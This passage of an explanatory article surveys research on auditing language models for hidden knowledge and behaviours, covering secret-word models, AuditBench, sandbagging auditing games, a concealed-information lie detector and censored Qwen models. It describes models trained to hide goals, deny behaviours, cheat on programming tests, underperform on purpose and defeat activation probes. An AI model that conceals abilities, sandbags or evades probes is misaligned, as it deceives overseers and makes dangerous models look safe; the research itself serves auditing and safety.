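| Answer to an ordinary request | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| The same, plus information from activations | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Answer to a direct question about the secret | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, plus information from activations | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| The same, plus an answer to a changed prompt | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

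The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would score 50 on the gender. The figures for the coded instruction are scores out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came.

The activations contained useful information about all three kinds of secret. But when the auditor asked directly, changing the prompt worked better than reading the activations. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. It needs the word "gold" to give a hint about gold, but not to say that it can't reveal the word. The secret may therefore be in the weights but not in the activations during a refusal.

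A planted secret can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained the word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This left strong traces in the activations, so methods that read the activations seemed much more effective than they were. The results above come from models that were also trained on ten times as much unrelated conversation.

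Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. When asked what word the other model was hiding, it answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For the coded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%, still far below the result from changing the prompt. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that the model reading the activations is itself trained, so it could acquire blind spots for the information it is supposed to reveal.

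### Audits for hidden behaviour

Finding a secret is harder when the auditor doesn't know what kind of secret to look for. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four human teams investigated a model that had been trained to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that objective. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

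Testing auditing tools on one model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and others give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team taught each model its behaviour, then trained it not to admit to having that behaviour.

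The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the auditor could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied prompts and didn't need access to the weights.

Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker kind of training against admitting it. With the stronger kind, they slightly lowered it. The agent did worst on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger training, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all the tools.

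Sometimes a tool found a clue that the agent couldn't use. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the expected test results. A tool that describes activations picked out features related to programming contests, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating. A more capable agent might have understood the clue, so these success rates depend partly on the agent's ability.

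### Underperforming on purpose

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested human auditors against people who were trying to fool them. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, and a model that sandbags on these tests will look safer than it is.

One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys. The team could use the password to prove that the sandbaggers still had the ability. Three or four auditors, who were not given the password, spent 160 hours questioning the models, studying their answers and running probes on their activations. They classified only one model correctly, flagging all three decoys as sandbaggers and missing one of the two real ones.

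The decoys set off the probes because they had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The missed model had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked ordinary.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

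Training on one correct answer to a test question did, however, make both sandbaggers perform as well as they could. The same training sometimes improved the decoys too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could therefore remove this kind of concealment without finding out whether it was there. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including five simpler ones from a practice round, and a single team of auditors, which they say is too few to estimate how often such audits would fail.

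### The concealed information test

Police can test a suspect who denies knowing about a crime by showing him a true detail among plausible alternatives, such as the stolen necklace among other pieces of jewellery. They measure whether his body responds more strongly to the necklace than to the other pieces, which an innocent person's body would have no reason to do.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted this to multiple-choice questions. He presents a question with all its possible answers and records the vector x at the last token of each answer, in one of the model's layers. Using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything, he then calculates a direction w:

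```
w = average of (x for the right answer − mean x for the wrong answers)
score of an answer = w · x
```

Suppose a new question asks for the capital of Australia, and the scores are 2.1 for Canberra, 0.8 for Sydney, 0.3 for Melbourne and 0.2 for Perth. Dingeto would conclude that the model recognises Canberra. If the model answers "Sydney", the gap between the top score and the score for its answer is 1.3. A large gap suggests concealment, because a model that didn't know the capital would probably not favour one answer so clearly.

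He told eight models from five families to give answers that conflicted with what they knew. The right answer got the highest score 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. On questions that the models couldn't answer, the figure was 28% to 40%. He then tested versions of one model, Gemma 2 9B, that others or he himself had trained to conceal or forget what it knew:

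| Version of the model | Right answer scores highest | The same, for questions it couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contains a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
| Locked with a password by another team | 93% | about 30% |
| Trained by another team to block certain answers | 90% | about 30% |
| After unlearning | 39% | 35% |

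The paper's summary gives a range of 85% to 93% for recognition under concealment, but this range excludes the model trained to imitate a weaker one. That model's result deserves more attention, because the same kind of imitation fooled the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

Dingeto also checked whether the model uses this direction. When he added w to the activations at a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So adding w can change the model's choice, though it usually doesn't.

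Telling concealment from ignorance was harder. When a question whose answer the trained model was hiding was paired with one it couldn't answer, the gap between scores was larger for the hidden answer about 72% of the time. A detector that used only the model's outputs reached about 65%.

### Hidden or removed?

The drop after unlearning is the most interesting result, because developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge need to know whether it worked. Before unlearning, the right answer scored highest 85% of the time. Afterwards, this fell almost to the level for questions the model had never been able to answer. But a run meant to remove only cybersecurity knowledge also lowered recognition in biology from 91% to 68% and in chemistry from 76% to 51%, so a low score might partly reflect wider damage to the model.

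Dingeto counts knowledge as removed if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back. He accepts that light retraining can restore some of it, and cites research reporting that this can happen even when the retraining material is unrelated. Storing the weights with fewer bits can also bring back answers after unlearning. So a low score shows that the knowledge no longer appears in the activations in its usual form, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. Nor does a low score show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or the model never had it.

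The test also needs a list of possible answers. When a question has no such list, Dingeto makes one from the model's own replies, but he says the method doesn't cover open-ended reasoning. To detect concealment, the test needs a copy of the model from before it was trained to conceal. Dingeto trained several of the models himself, each only once, and his paper is a preprint from September 2026.

The test's most serious limit is that training can defeat it. Dingeto trained a model to give wrong answers unless a trigger was present and to suppress the recognition signal. Without the trigger, the right answer then scored highest only 34% of the time, against 31% for questions the model couldn't answer. More powerful probes did no better. With the trigger, the model still got 71% of the questions right, so it had kept its knowledge.

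Without the trigger, the model was right only 11% of the time, while random guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time. To do worse than chance, it must still have been using some information about which answer was correct. Dingeto couldn't find that information where he probed, even though he had trained the model himself and had all of its weights.

### Secrets that no researcher planted

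Some models conceal information that no researcher planted in them. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the religious movement Falun Gong. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about such subjects. The models often refused to answer or made false claims, but sometimes answered truthfully.

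Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts on the researchers' list. After they trained it on examples of honest answers about other subjects, it gave 73%. The examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must already have had them. Simple changes to the prompt also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated every false answer.

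The censored models could also recognise many of their own false statements about subjects they were trained to censor. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, the censored model judged the answer almost as accurately as an uncensored model did.

These cases are more realistic than a secret word, but people still trained the models to withhold the information. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the results are weak evidence about facts that a model never reveals.

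A secret that no one intended might be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations. Cywiński and colleagues expect a secret formed during long, varied training to be more spread out.

Sandbagging that a model developed on its own might also be easier to find. The people who trained Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers were trying to defeat the auditors, and someone who wants to hide a behaviour can do so in ways that ordinary training is unlikely to produce, such as the undetectable backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues constructed. The same people trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself that it should do badly on a test might write down its reasons, and an auditor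 could read them.

Experiments with planted secrets show that a model can use information while denying that it has it, and that people with the weights can fail to notice. They can't show how often this happens in models that nobody trained to keep secrets. When Taylor and colleagues' auditors missed a sandbagging model, the team that had trained it could tell them they had missed it. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can say whether the model has no secret or the auditors missed one.
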